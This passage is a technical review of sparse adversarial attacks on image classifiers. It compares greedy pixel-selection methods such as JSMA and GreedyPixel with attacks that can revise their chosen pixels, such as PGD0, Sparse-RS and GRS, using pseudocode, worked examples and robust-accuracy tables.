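Nothing about a neural network ensures that its margin is submodular, or that $\gamma$ is much above zero. Pixel c already breaks submodularity, because it adds 5 on its own but 6 after b. A more extreme case is a targeted attack in which the target class trails two other classes by 10 each. Pixel b cuts the first class's lead by 11, and pixel c cuts the second's by 11. Hundreds of other pixels cut both leads by only 0.1. Changing both b and c puts the target class on top, but changing only one leaves it 10 behind the other class. Forward selection therefore prefers the weak pixels and needs 101 of them instead of two. Here $\gamma$ is zero, so the guarantee gives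 no useful bound. With enough pixels that are each weak enough, the excess could be arbitrarily large.

### How feature selection reverses its choices

Early methods for avoiding the nesting effect alternated between adding and removing features. The plus-l-minus-r method, which Stearns published in 1976, adds $l$ features and then removes $r$, but the user has to choose both numbers in advance. Pudil, Novovičová and Kittler introduced floating search in 1994, which decides during the run how many features to remove. Somol and colleagues describe its forward version in three steps:

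1. Add the feature that helps most.
2. Provisionally remove the feature that contributes least.
3. If the remaining set is the best of its size so far, keep the removal and repeat step 2. Otherwise, put the feature back and return to step 1.

Floating search would solve the example with a, b and c. It first adds a and b. Removing either would leave a single pixel no better than a, so it keeps both and adds c. It then removes a, because b and c together gain 11, more than the 8 from a and b.

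With a budget of two pixels, this works only if the search is allowed to use three temporarily. Somol and colleagues similarly recommend letting the search go past the target size, because it usually finds a better set when it returns to that size.

Floating search can still pursue poor sets because it accepts every addition, whether or not it improves the set. If additions also had to improve the set, the search could add and remove the same feature forever. Somol and colleagues' adaptive version returns to the best known set when an addition leads to a worse one of the same size. It also tries groups of features when no single change helps. On two datasets with 60 and 65 features, it found slightly better sets than ordinary floating search but took longer. Images have many more pixels than these datasets have features, so testing groups in an attack would take far more computation.

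An early mistake can also lead to further mistakes. *Compressed Sensing Signal Recovery via Forward-Backward Pursuit* (2012) gives an example in which a forward method has to find the two frequencies that make up a signal. The method first picks a wrong frequency, then picks more wrong ones to compensate, and never finds the right two. The paper's own method can remove earlier choices, but the paper does not give a complete theoretical analysis of it.

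### What forward-backward methods can guarantee

Zhang, in *Adaptive Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithm for Sparse Learning with Linear Models*, objects that forward selection, which builds a linear regression model one feature at a time, "can never correct mistakes made in earlier steps". In his example, two features together predict the outcome exactly, but a third is the best single predictor. Forward selection picks the third feature first, then adds the other two, and keeps all three.

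Zhang's method, FoBa, removes a feature if that increases the error by no more than half of what an earlier addition reduced it by. With pixels a, b and c, adding c lowers the margin by 4, so FoBa may then remove a pixel if that raises the margin by at most 2. Removing pixel a raises it by only 1, which leaves b and c. The limit also ensures that FoBa eventually stops, because every addition must reduce the error by more than a fixed threshold and removals can undo at most half of that reduction.

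Zhang proves that FoBa finds exactly the right features with high probability if the outcome depends on only a few features, their weights are large enough to stand out from the noise, and no small group of features is too close to redundant. No similar theorem can hold for forward selection, because it fails on his three-feature example, which meets these conditions.

Zhang also ran 50 simulations with 100 data points and 500 moderately correlated features, five of which affected the outcome. Each method selected five features. On average, FoBa got 0.76 of them wrong and forward selection got 1.8 wrong. Zhang notes that forward selection works well when the features are uncorrelated, so the benefit of removing features depends on how strongly they are correlated.

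Zhang also criticizes backward elimination when features far outnumber data points. The full model then fits the data perfectly, even after any single feature is removed, so the fit doesn't show which features matter. The Carlini-Wagner attack may face a similar difficulty in its early rounds, when hundreds of other pixels can make up for the loss of almost any one. It does at least score each pixel's contribution to the current solution.

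Backward elimination has strong guarantees in some regression problems. *On the Optimality of Backward Regression* (2021) studies these guarantees for sparse recovery, where a solution with few features is known to exist, and proposes methods that combine forward and backward steps. *Sparse Optimization on General Atomic Sets* (2019) covers a broader class of sparse problems and shows that many forward-backward methods have guarantees no worse than forward selection alone. This does not prove that removing earlier choices improves the result, and the paper describes the forward-backward approach as heuristic at its core.

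None of these guarantees carries over directly to attacks on neural networks. Linear regression can calculate the best weights for any chosen set of features, but an attack has to search for the best colours and may miss them, and JSMA with full steps does not readjust its colours at all. In Zhang's test on housing prices, FoBa fitted the training data better than forward selection at every set size but predicted new data less well with larger sets. The attacker's problem is easier in this respect, since this kind of overfitting does not matter when an attack needs to fool the classifier on only one image.

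Being able to remove pixels is also not always enough. In the targeted example with hundreds of weak pixels, floating search and FoBa would still keep adding weak ones, because adding b or c alone gains nothing. Starting from two weak pixels, swapping one for either b or c would make the result slightly worse. Only swapping both for b and c at once would reach the two-pixel solution.

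## How do attacks that can take a pixel back work?

The simplest way to take a pixel back is to finish a greedy search and then restore the pixels that didn't need to change. Other attacks choose the whole support (the set of changed pixels) again at every step, or swap a few pixels at a time. The attacks also differ in whether they check that a step helped before keeping it. This check matters most when the gradient is unreliable.

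### Removing surplus pixels at the end

*Greedy Fool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) presents GreedyFool, a white-box attack that first adds pixels and then drops those it doesn't need. The adding stage is forward selection. At each iteration, the attack computes the gradient of the margin at the current image, adds the pixels with the largest gradients to its selection, and moves all the selected pixels along the gradient. This stage can revise the colours of selected pixels but never deselects one, and it ends when the label changes. An optional distortion map steers the selection away from places where a change would be easy to see.

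The dropping stage then tests the selected pixels one by one:

```
necessary = empty set

repeat until every changed pixel is in necessary:
    1. take the pixel with the smallest change
       that is not in necessary
    2. return it to its original value
    3. rescale the remaining changes to several strengths
    4. if any of these images has a wrong label,
       keep the one with the weakest changes;
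       otherwise undo operations 2 and 3
       and put the pixel in necessary
```

In the earlier example with a, b and c, this stage drops the unnecessary pixel a and ends with the best pair.

But GreedyFool cannot exchange one pixel for another. Suppose a fourth pixel, e, gains 5 once a and b have changed, while c would gain only 4. The adding stage then ends with a, b and e. If removing any one of them makes the attack fail, the dropping stage keeps all three, and c is never added. GreedyFool also never retests a pixel it has marked as necessary, even though later removals rescale the other changes and might make that pixel unnecessary.

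Dong and colleagues measured the effect of the dropping stage on ImageNet, letting each colour value change by at most 10 of its 255 levels. Every version of the attack succeeded on all the images.

| Version | Mean pixels changed | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding only | 537.10 | 188 |
| Adding, then dropping | 426.77 | 161 |
| Adding only, with distortion map | 607.22 | 243.5 |
| Adding, then dropping, with distortion map | 552.11 | 222.5 |

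Dropping reduced the mean by 21% without the distortion map and by 9% with it. Not all of this surplus comes from wrong early choices. Under such a tight limit on each change, GreedyFool adds one pixel in the first iteration, two in the second, and so on, so after 19 iterations it has selected 190 pixels, 19 of them in the last batch. If a few of those 19 were enough to change the label, the others are surplus even if every earlier choice was right. The ablation also does not show how many pixels dropping removes when a pixel may take any colour.

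### Sampling whole combinations

CornerSearch avoids building up a support at all. After it has tried every pixel with every extreme colour, it ranks these single-pixel changes by how far each one raises a wrong class's logit relative to the correct one. It makes one ranking for each wrong class and another for whichever wrong class is highest. It then draws combinations from the top $N$ changes of a ranking, where the change in place $i$ has the probability

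$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}.$$

With $N = 100$, each draw has a 1.99% chance of picking the first change and a 0.01% chance of picking the last. The attack tries a fixed number of two-pixel combinations from each ranking, then three-pixel combinations, and so on until the label changes or the attack reaches its limit.

If the ranking holds only a, b and c, CornerSearch draws them with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Two draws produce b and c with probability 2 × 3/9 × 1/9, or 7.4%, so it needs 13.5 samples on average to find the pair that forward selection misses. Croce and Hein considered changing the best pixel and then repeating the single-pixel tests, but rejected this because it takes too much computation and because a poor early choice would spoil the rest.

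Each sample is independent of the previous one, so the attack cannot get stuck on a bad combination, but it also cannot build on one that almost succeeds. If changes that work well together have half of the total probability, ten draws will all be such changes in about one sample in a thousand, and twenty draws in about one in a million. The attack also ranks pixels on the original image, so a pixel that helps only in combination with others may never reach the top $N$.

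### Gradient steps that choose the support again

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack for the L-infinity distance. It takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest permitted image, an operation called projection. Croce and Hein's PGD0 adapts this to the L0 distance. Each gradient step can change every pixel, and the projection then keeps the $k$ most important changes and undoes the rest.

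To compare the changes, PGD0 first cuts each pixel's new value $y_i$ back to the legal range, which gives $z_i$. With $x_i$ as the original value, the gain from keeping the change is

$$\phi_i = \|y_i - x_i\|^2 - \|y_i - z_i\|^2.$$

For a pixel that stays within the range, the gain is the squared size of its change. The $k$ pixels with the largest gains form the new support, so any pixel can leave at one step and return at a later one.

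The projection tends to keep pixels that are already in the support. Suppose the budget is one pixel and the attack has already changed pixel p by 0.6. The next step moves p by another 0.1 and pixel q by 0.5. The gains are 0.49 for p and 0.25 for q, so p stays and q returns to its original value. Because q starts from zero again at the next step, it may never enter the support, even though each step moves it five times as far as p. Larger steps reduce this advantage. If a step pushes a grey pixel past white, its gain is $(1 - x)(2y - 1 - x)$, which for a large step depends mainly on the size of the step and how much the pixel could brighten. PGD0 then comes close to choosing the $k$ pixels with the best first-order predictions.

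*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) separates the choice of pixels from the choice of colours. Its attack, sPGD, stores a colour change and a continuous score for each pixel, and changes only the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. It alternates between gradient steps on the scores and on the colour changes. A pixel's score rises when the gradient indicates that applying its stored colour change would help the attack.

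In Zhong and Liu's sPGD, a pixel outside the support keeps its score between steps, which gives it a better chance of entering than in PGD0. Suppose pixel p is in the support with a score of 2.0, and pixel q is outside it with a score of 1.4. If p's score stays the same and each step raises q's by 0.25, q overtakes p after three steps. When progress stalls, sPGD redraws the mask, so many pixels may leave at once. One version of the attack uses a sparse, projected gradient, and the other uses the gradient without the projection.

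Both PGD0 and sPGD move to the new image whether or not the margin has fallen. They can undo a bad choice later, but only if the gradient points away from it.

### A smooth substitute for the pixel count

PGD0 and sPGD need a budget. σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, introduced, is a minimum-norm attack that looks for the smallest count directly. It counts colour channels instead of pixels. Since the true count has no useful gradient, the attack replaces it with

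$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to channel $i$. An unchanged channel counts as 0, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The slope is steepest at a change of about 0.02 and more than a thousand times smaller at 0.5. Following the gradient therefore pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones.

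The attack minimises this count, divided by the number of channels, plus a loss that is positive only while the label is correct. While the label is correct, the steps mainly lower the margin. Once the label is wrong, the loss is zero and the steps only reduce the count, until the label becomes correct again. The attack can cross the class boundary many times, and it returns the adversarial image with the fewest changed channels that it has found.

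The smooth count makes changes small but not exactly zero. Cinà and colleagues found that with this term alone, the attack changed every channel slightly. σ-zero therefore sets all changes below a threshold $\tau$ to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the model misclassifies the image and falls when the model classifies it correctly.

A channel leaves the support when its change drops below $\tau$. To return, it has to move by at least $\tau$ in a single step, or the attack resets it. The algorithm scales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1, which limits each channel's movement per step to the step size $\eta$. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero. Once $\eta$ is smaller than $\tau$, no channel can return unless $\tau$ falls as well. The late phase of a run can therefore resemble backward elimination, although early choices are reversible.

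### Random swaps, kept only if they help

Sparse-RS, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, introduced, uses no gradient. It is a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's scores, and it works with a fixed budget:

```
support = k random pixels, each with a random extreme colour

repeat until the attack succeeds or the queries run out:
    1. pick q random pixels A inside the support
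       and q random pixels B outside it
    2. return the pixels in A to their original colours
    3. give each pixel in B a random extreme colour
    4. keep the new image if its loss is lower;
       otherwise go back to the previous image
```

For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin. For targeted attacks, it is the cross-entropy for the target class.

Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels at a time as the run goes on. With a budget of 200 pixels, 10,000 queries and the settings for untargeted ImageNet attacks, it swaps 30 pixels at a time for the first 50 queries and 3 at a time after query 8,000. Croce and colleagues compare this to the shrinking step size in gradient methods, since large moves lower the loss quickly at the start and small ones refine a nearly successful solution.

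With a budget of two, this attack can solve the example with a, b and c by swapping a for c. Unlike floating search, it never needs to exceed the budget to do this. On a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, it tries this swap with the right colour about once in 4,088 queries, because it randomly picks one of the two changed pixels to restore, one of the other 1,022 to change, and either white or black.

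The attack can change its choice of pixels more easily than its choice of colours. It can restore a dropped pixel at the next accepted swap, but a pixel keeps its colour for as long as it stays in the support. To recolour it, the attack has to drop it in one accepted swap and add it back in another.

### What the acceptance rule is worth

The acceptance rule makes random swaps efficient even in an image with about a thousand pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* demonstrates this with a simplified image of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful. Each helpful pixel in the support lowers the margin by the same amount. The attack has a budget of 20 pixels and succeeds once the support contains 10 helpful ones.

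Consider first an attack that accepts every step and whose gradient carries no information about which pixels help. Each support it tries is then no better than a random one. A support of 20 pixels contains $\binom{20}{10}$ = 184,756 groups of 10, and the probability that all the pixels in a given group are helpful is at most $(50/1024)^{10}$. The chance of success at any step is therefore at most

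$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about once in 70 million steps.

Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. If the support already contains $j$ helpful pixels, a swap improves it when the attack drops one of the $20 - j$ unhelpful pixels and adds one of the $50 - j$ helpful ones that are still outside. The expected number of steps until the support contains 10 helpful pixels is

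$$\sum_{j=0}^{9} \frac{20 \times 1004}{(20-j)(50-j)} \approx 300.$$

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps to find and the tenth takes about 45. The attack slows down as its set of chosen pixels improves, because there are fewer unhelpful pixels to drop and fewer helpful ones left to find. By the same formula, filling all 20 places with helpful pixels would take about 2,070 steps. Croce and colleagues had earlier derived this formula for Sparse-RS on linear classifiers with 0/1 inputs.

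The calculation assumes that every new pixel gets its best colour. If only one of the eight extreme colours works, an attack that colours pixels at random needs about 2,400 steps instead of 300. The calculation also assumes that gains are additive, which is harder to judge. On real networks, the effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of dropping one pixel and adding another, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00, but this doesn't establish how the many pixels in a support interact.

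The comparison also does not measure the benefit of taking pixels back, because both attacks can do that. An attack that never removes pixels could test random ones one at a time and keep each one that lowers the margin. In the same simplified image, it would collect 10 helpful pixels in about 225 steps, which is faster than swapping. Keeping pixels permanently does no harm here because the gains are additive and the attack checks each pixel before keeping it. That check accounts for the entire gap between 70 million and 300.

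The figure of 70 million applies only when the gradient is uninformative. PGD0 and sPGD usually have a useful gradient to follow, and Sparse-RS does not use the gradient.

### Letting the gradient propose the swaps

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces, keeps the acceptance rule of Sparse-RS and uses the gradient to make better proposals:

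```
support = k random pixels with random colours
compute the margin and the gradient

repeat until the label changes or the steps run out:
    1. score the pixels outside the support for adding
       and the pixels inside it for dropping
    2. draw q pixels to add and q to drop, favouring
       good scores and skipping the tabu list
    3. put all of these pixels on the tabu list
    4. restore the dropped pixels, and give each added pixel
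       the extreme colour that the gradient favours
    5. compute the new margin and gradient
    6. if the margin is lower, keep the new image
       and clear the tabu list;
       otherwise go back to the previous image
```

The number of swapped pixels again shrinks during the run, starting at 80% of the budget. Each step takes one forward pass to compute the margin and one backward pass to compute the gradient. When the margin is 0.5 or more, the attack uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, but it still uses the margin to decide whether to keep a swap.

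**Scores and colours.** The add score is the first-order prediction of how far the margin would fall if the pixel took its best colour. For a pixel with channel values $x_{ic}$ and gradients $g_{ic}$, it is

$$\Phi_i = \sum_c \max\big(-g_{ic}(1 - x_{ic}),\; g_{ic}\,x_{ic}\big).$$

Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the margin's gradient there is (−2, 1, 0.5). Adding red lowers the margin, and so does removing green or blue. The best colour according to the gradient is therefore (1, 0, 0), and the add score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.55.

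The gradient is safer to use for choosing a pixel's colour than for ranking pixels, because the colour depends only on the gradient's sign in each channel, while the ranking requires comparing its size across the whole image. Even so, the gradient often misses the best colour. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, it chose the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases. On five ImageNet networks, it did so in 15% to 23% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.

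The drop score estimates how much a pixel in the support currently contributes. It is the pixel's change multiplied by the gradient at the current image, as in the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack. GRS is more likely to drop pixels with a lower estimated contribution.

GRS draws pixels at random, favoring those with better scores. It rescales each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then draws pixels with probabilities proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the rescaled score. For dropping, it reverses the sign of the scores so that pixels with low contributions are more likely to be drawn. The temperature $T$ controls how closely the draw follows the ranking. A very high temperature makes all pixels equally likely, as in Sparse-RS, and a temperature near zero always selects the top pixel.

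GRS adds pixels at a temperature of 4, so a pixel three standard deviations above the average is about twice as likely to be drawn next as an average pixel. It drops pixels at a temperature of 1, which makes such a pixel about 20 times as likely to be drawn next.

The temperatures differ because the drop score is more reliable than the add score. The paper stopped searches partway and compared the predictions with the true effects of adding or dropping each pixel. On four ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks, the drop score had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effect, compared with only 0.06 to 0.12 for the add score. The highest add scores were especially misleading. On two of these networks, the gradient predicted that adding a pixel from the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05. The margin curved most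 at the pixels with the steepest gradients.

A few add scores on these images are also extremely high, so at a temperature of 2 or less, the draws on three of the networks would effectively be limited to between one and three of about 50,000 pixels.

A high temperature also limits the damage when the gradient is wrong. Suppose GRS draws a single pixel, the scores follow a normal distribution, and the helpful moves score half a standard deviation below the average. At a temperature of 4, the attack finds a helpful move at least 86% as often as it would by drawing uniformly at random. At a temperature of 1, the guarantee falls to 37%.

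This is a real risk on networks whose training included sPGD's adversarial examples. On two such CIFAR-10 networks, both scores correlated negatively with the true values. On one of them, dropping a pixel sampled at a temperature of 1 raised the margin by 0.44 on average, while dropping a random pixel raised it by 0.32. The acceptance rule prevents GRS from keeping swaps that make the result worse, but the attack still wastes steps proposing them.

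When GRS rejects a swap, the image, its gradient and the pixel scores stay the same, so the attack would keep proposing the same few pixels. To prevent this, a tabu list excludes every pixel that GRS has proposed adding or dropping since the last accepted swap. An accepted swap clears the list, because the gradient has changed and a pixel that was useless before may now help. A pixel that GRS has just dropped can therefore return at the next step. The attack also clears the list when either side has fewer than $q$ pixels left to draw.

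### Greedy acceptance is not an irreversible choice

Sparse-RS and GRS are still greedy, because they keep only swaps that lower the margin. JSMA is greedy in a different sense, because it commits to the pair of pixels that looks best and can never restore it. The table therefore shows separately whether an attack can revise the set of pixels it changes and how it decides whether to keep a step.

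| Attack | Can a pixel leave the support? | Can it return? | Which steps does the attack keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, full steps | No | – | Every step |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | Yes | No | Removals after which the L2 attack still succeeds |
| GreedyFool | Only after the attack has succeeded | No | Every addition, and removals that leave the label wrong |
| PGD0 and sPGD | Yes | Yes | Every step |
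| σ-zero | Yes | Yes, if the step size is large enough | Every step, but it returns the best image found |
| Sparse-RS and GRS | Yes | Yes | Only swaps that lower the loss |

CornerSearch does not fit in the table because it has no current support to revise.

An attack that can remove pixels can still get stuck at a local optimum if it rejects every swap that makes the result worse. This happens in the earlier targeted example with hundreds of weak pixels. When the support contains two weak pixels, swapping just one of them for b or c makes the result slightly worse, so the attack rejects the swap, even though it is allowed to remove either pixel.

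Swapping both pixels at once for b and c would succeed, which is one reason to start with large swaps. But an attack that draws both pixels at random has to find that pair among hundreds of thousands. With a budget of two, Sparse-RS's usual schedule never swaps more than one pixel at a time.

An attack that accepts every step can pass through a worse support to reach a better one, but it can just as easily lose a good support. Restarting is a safer way out of a local optimum because each new run begins with a different random support. Croce and colleagues gave Sparse-RS five random restarts of 10,000 queries each when they tested two MNIST classifiers designed to resist several kinds of attack.

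## How much of the gap comes from irreversible choices?

Attacks that can take a pixel back usually beat JSMA, but they also differ from it in how they score pixels, choose colours and decide whether to accept a step. Measuring the effect of irreversible choices alone would require running the same attack twice, with the same scoring method, colours, acceptance rule and amount of computation, and letting only one version restore pixels during the search. The papers that introduce CornerSearch, Taylor JSMA, GreedyPixel and GRS report no such experiment. Croce and Hein cited the risk of a poor early choice as one reason to avoid greedy search, but they did not test how much harm such a choice does.

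*GreedyFool* (Dong et al., 2020) comes closest to measuring the effect of irreversible choices, because it tests its attack with and without the stage that drops pixels. It attributes the surplus pixels to the greedy first stage. But the dropping stage starts only after the attack has succeeded, so the test does not show how often being unable to exchange a pixel makes an attack fail within a fixed budget.

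Combey and colleagues kept JSMA's loop, in which a changed value stays changed, and improved only the score used to choose pixels. On the GTSRB traffic signs, untargeted JSMA succeeded on 91.35% of images with 20.66 changes on average. The version with the improved score, Taylor JSMA, needed 15.86 changes, and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack needed 13.56. Better scoring alone therefore closed about two thirds of the gap. On CIFAR-10, it closed about 41% in a rougher comparison of targeted attacks.

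Once the Carlini-Wagner attack removes a pixel from the set it may change, it cannot put that pixel back, so the rest of the gap doesn't measure the effect of irreversible choices either. Better evidence has to come from attacks that can revise the whole set of changed pixels.

### GreedyPixel: an order fixed in advance

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that ranks all the pixels before changing any. For each pixel, the attack adds up the absolute values of the margin's derivatives with respect to the colour channels, and it puts the pixels with the largest totals first. The derivatives come from the target network in white-box mode and from a surrogate, another network that the attacker can inspect, in black-box mode.

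```
order = pixels ranked by the gradient at the original image

go through the order, returning to the top after the last pixel:
    1. try every combination of raising or lowering
       each colour channel of this pixel by epsilon
    2. find the combination with the lowest margin
    3. keep it if the margin is lower than before;
       otherwise leave the pixel as it is
    4. stop if the label is wrong or the queries run out
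```

A colour pixel has eight combinations, so each visit takes eight queries. The attack is more careful than JSMA because it chooses colours by trying them and never accepts a change that raises the margin.

However, none of the eight combinations is the pixel's original colour, so a later pass can recolour a changed pixel but cannot restore it. Wang and colleagues state that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can lower the loss further. This is certain only after a pass in which the attack accepts no changes, because a pixel rejected early may become useful once others have changed. Even that pass does not test whether restoring a pixel would help.

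The attack can also recompute its ranking every $N$ steps and return to the top of the list. The paper's pseudocode passes the original image to the ranking step each time, which would reproduce the same order, so the refresh presumably uses the current image. Refreshing lowered the success rate in Wang and colleagues' tests, in which no colour value could change by more than 4 of its 255 levels. With a refresh every 100 steps, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 97.4% in white-box mode and to 40.0% in black-box mode. Because each refresh sends the attack back to the top of the list, it may visit the same pixels repeatedly and never reach others, which could explain the drop even if a fresh ranking is no worse than an old one.

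### The comparison with GRS

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests GreedyPixel against GRS on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with a budget of 20 pixels. The networks classified 48% to 69% of the images correctly after GreedyPixel, but only 3% to 12% after GRS. The difference on individual networks was between 45 and 62 percentage points.

The test enforced the budget by cutting GreedyPixel's list to its top 20 pixels. The attack could choose colours for these pixels or leave some unchanged, but it could not try any other pixel. In the earlier example with a, b and c, a budget of two would leave it with a and b, so it would never test c.

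JSMA is less restricted than GreedyPixel because it computes a new Jacobian before choosing each pair of pixels. GreedyPixel ranks pixels using the original image, so its ranking is outdated after the first change. Its poor result therefore reflects both keeping bad pixels and using an outdated ranking, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

GreedyPixel's ranking also suits a different kind of attack, one that can change every colour value by the same small amount. In that case, the sum of the absolute derivatives is proportional to the predicted drop in the margin. When a pixel can take any colour, the predicted drop also depends on how far each colour value can move in the direction that lowers the margin. For example, a black pixel with large derivatives ranks near the top of GreedyPixel's list even if only darkening it would lower the margin, and it cannot get any darker.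 GRS would give this pixel an add score of zero.

Wang and colleagues also didn't design GreedyPixel for a budget of 20 pixels. When they allowed any colour and attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network in black-box mode, it succeeded on every image with an average of 318 queries, or about 40 visits to pixels. In their tests with small colour changes, allowing only 10% of the pixels to change cut its white-box success rate from 100% to 50.3%.

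GreedyPixel also computes only one gradient, which it uses to rank pixels, while GRS can compute a new one at each of its 10,000 steps. One GreedyPixel pass over 20 pixels takes 160 queries. Allowing more queries would not remove this difference, because once a pass accepts no change, every later pass repeats the same tests with the same results.

The comparison comes from the paper that introduces GRS, and the cut-off list is that paper's adaptation of GreedyPixel. GRS was not tuned on the test images, which removes one source of bias. But the paper includes only a promise to release its code and per-image results, and an independent test might find better settings for the other attacks.

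### Being able to revise is not enough

PGD0 and σ-zero can both drop a pixel and bring it back, yet they also did much worse than GRS. On the same nine networks, PGD0 left 15% to 30% of the images correctly classified and σ-zero left 19% to 37%. The table gives the robust accuracy on three of these networks. Each column heading gives the first author of the work in which the network was trained and the distance used in training.

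| Attack | Can pixels leave and return? | Keeps only steps that help? | Gowal, L-infinity | Sehwag, L-infinity | Sehwag, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | No | Yes | 49.3% | 50.5% | 58.4% |
| σ-zero | Yes | No | 23.3% | 23.4% | 26.9% |
| PGD0 | Yes | No | 23.7% | 21.4% | 15.1% |
| GRS, accepting every proposal | Yes | No | 26.1% | 25.6% | 24.4% |
| sPGD, projected | Yes | No | 9.4% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
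| Sparse-RS | Yes | Yes | 7.2% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| GRS | Yes | Yes | 4.6% | 5.0% | 6.4% |

PGD0 even lost to GreedyPixel on three of five ImageNet networks with a budget of 50 pixels, although PGD0 could choose a new set of pixels at every step and GreedyPixel had to work with a set chosen in advance. On the standard ResNet-50, for example, PGD0 left 48.2% of the images correctly classified and GreedyPixel left 42.2%.

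The settings may have hurt the results of PGD0 and σ-zero as well. PGD0 divided its 10,000 steps into 100 runs of 100 steps, which gave each run few steps to revise its choices. σ-zero searches without a pixel budget, but the test counted a success only if its final image differed from the original in at most 20 pixels. On ImageNet, where the budget was 50 pixels, σ-zero's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of GRS on two of the five networks.

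The version of GRS that accepts every proposal gives a cleaner comparison, because it can still exchange pixels and differs from ordinary GRS only in its acceptance rule. Across five CIFAR-10 settings and five ImageNet networks, it left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images unbroken than ordinary GRS. A probe of the search on the nine CIFAR-10 networks helps explain why. The paper estimates that only about 2% of the single swaps the probe would propose at that stage lower the margin, so an attack that accepts every swap makes dozens of harmful changes for each helpful one.

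The size of this effect is specific to GRS, which draws its proposals at random. sPGD also accepts every step, but it follows the gradient. It came much closer to GRS on all three networks in the table and did slightly better than GRS on the last one.

The choice of pixels to propose mattered less once the attack could check and reverse its steps. In the same paper, replacing the gradient-guided proposals in a simpler version of GRS with the random ones of Sparse-RS raised the share of unbroken images by only 1.3 to 5.9 points in the five CIFAR-10 settings. A badly chosen pixel usually wastes one step in GRS, but in JSMA it takes up part of the budget for the rest of the run. The effect of irreversible choices therefore depends on how often the attack chooses badly, and there may be no fixed share of the gap to attribute to each cause.

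Early choices still have some effect even when an attack can revise them. Two runs of the simpler GRS from different random supports beat a single longer run in 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 settings, even though the two runs together used slightly less computation. The improvement was at most 1.4 points, but it suggests that the search cannot always recover from a poor starting support.

### Does the gradient rank removals better than additions?

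*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures how often the gradient misjudges a pixel in GRS's add and drop scores. The table compares the predicted order of the pixels with their true order just before step 1,000. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they have no consistent relationship.

| Networks | Adding a pixel | Removing a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, four trained to resist attacks | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
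| ImageNet, one standard | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, four trained against L2 attacks | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, one transformer trained against L-infinity attacks | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional networks trained against L-infinity attacks | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, one standard | 0.00 | 0.14 |

On most of these networks, the gradient is a better guide to which pixel to remove than to which to add. On the first four ImageNet networks, an attack that followed the removal ranking lost 35% to 37% less margin per dropped pixel than one that dropped pixels at random.

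This might give backward elimination an advantage, since it depends on ranking removals. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack scores pixels in much the same way. But the measurements do not show that its removals are reliable:

- The tests removed pixels from a small support, such as 50 pixels with extreme colours. The Carlini-Wagner attack starts with small changes across the whole image.
- After each removal, the Carlini-Wagner attack recolours the remaining pixels. The tests left them as they were, so they measured a different cost.
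- On the four convolutional CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks, the gradient ranked removals no better than additions, and on most of them it did worse.

Backward elimination also makes many more decisions. To end with 20 changed pixels in a 32 by 32 image, it must remove 1,004 pixels, while forward selection adds only 20. Scoring each removal more reliably therefore does not guarantee a better final set, although most of the early removals probably matter little.

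Part of the difference in the ImageNet results may come from which pixels the gradient was used to rank. Only 50 pixels were candidates for removal, all of which had already been through a search, while more than 50,000 were candidates for addition. Most of those had almost no effect, so ranking them correctly would be difficult and of little use.

Ranking errors seem to affect which attacks succeed. Both sPGD and Sparse-RS can revise their choice of pixels, so irreversibility cannot explain where one beats the other, but only sPGD uses the gradient. On 12 CIFAR-10 networks, including two trained against sparse attacks, sPGD won on the five where the removal correlation was at least 0.36, and Sparse-RS won on the seven where it was 0.25 or lower. The rank correlation between this measure and the gap between the two attacks was 0.94.

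### Ranking errors or interactions between pixels?

An early choice can be wrong because the gradient gave a poor estimate of the pixel's effect, or because the pixel combines badly with pixels chosen later. The same paper tested for interactions by comparing the effect of a swap with the sum of the separate effects of its addition and its removal. The two would be equal if the pixels did not interact.

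In the example with a, b and c, the effect of a swap does not equal the sum of the effects of its two changes. Suppose the attack has changed a and b. Adding c lowers the margin by 4 and restoring a raises it by 3, so the sum predicts that replacing a with c will lower the margin by 1. It actually lowers it by 3. The sum also predicts that replacing b with c will lower the margin by 2, but that swap leaves the margin unchanged. An attack that chose swaps by these sums would replace b and miss the swap that succeeds.

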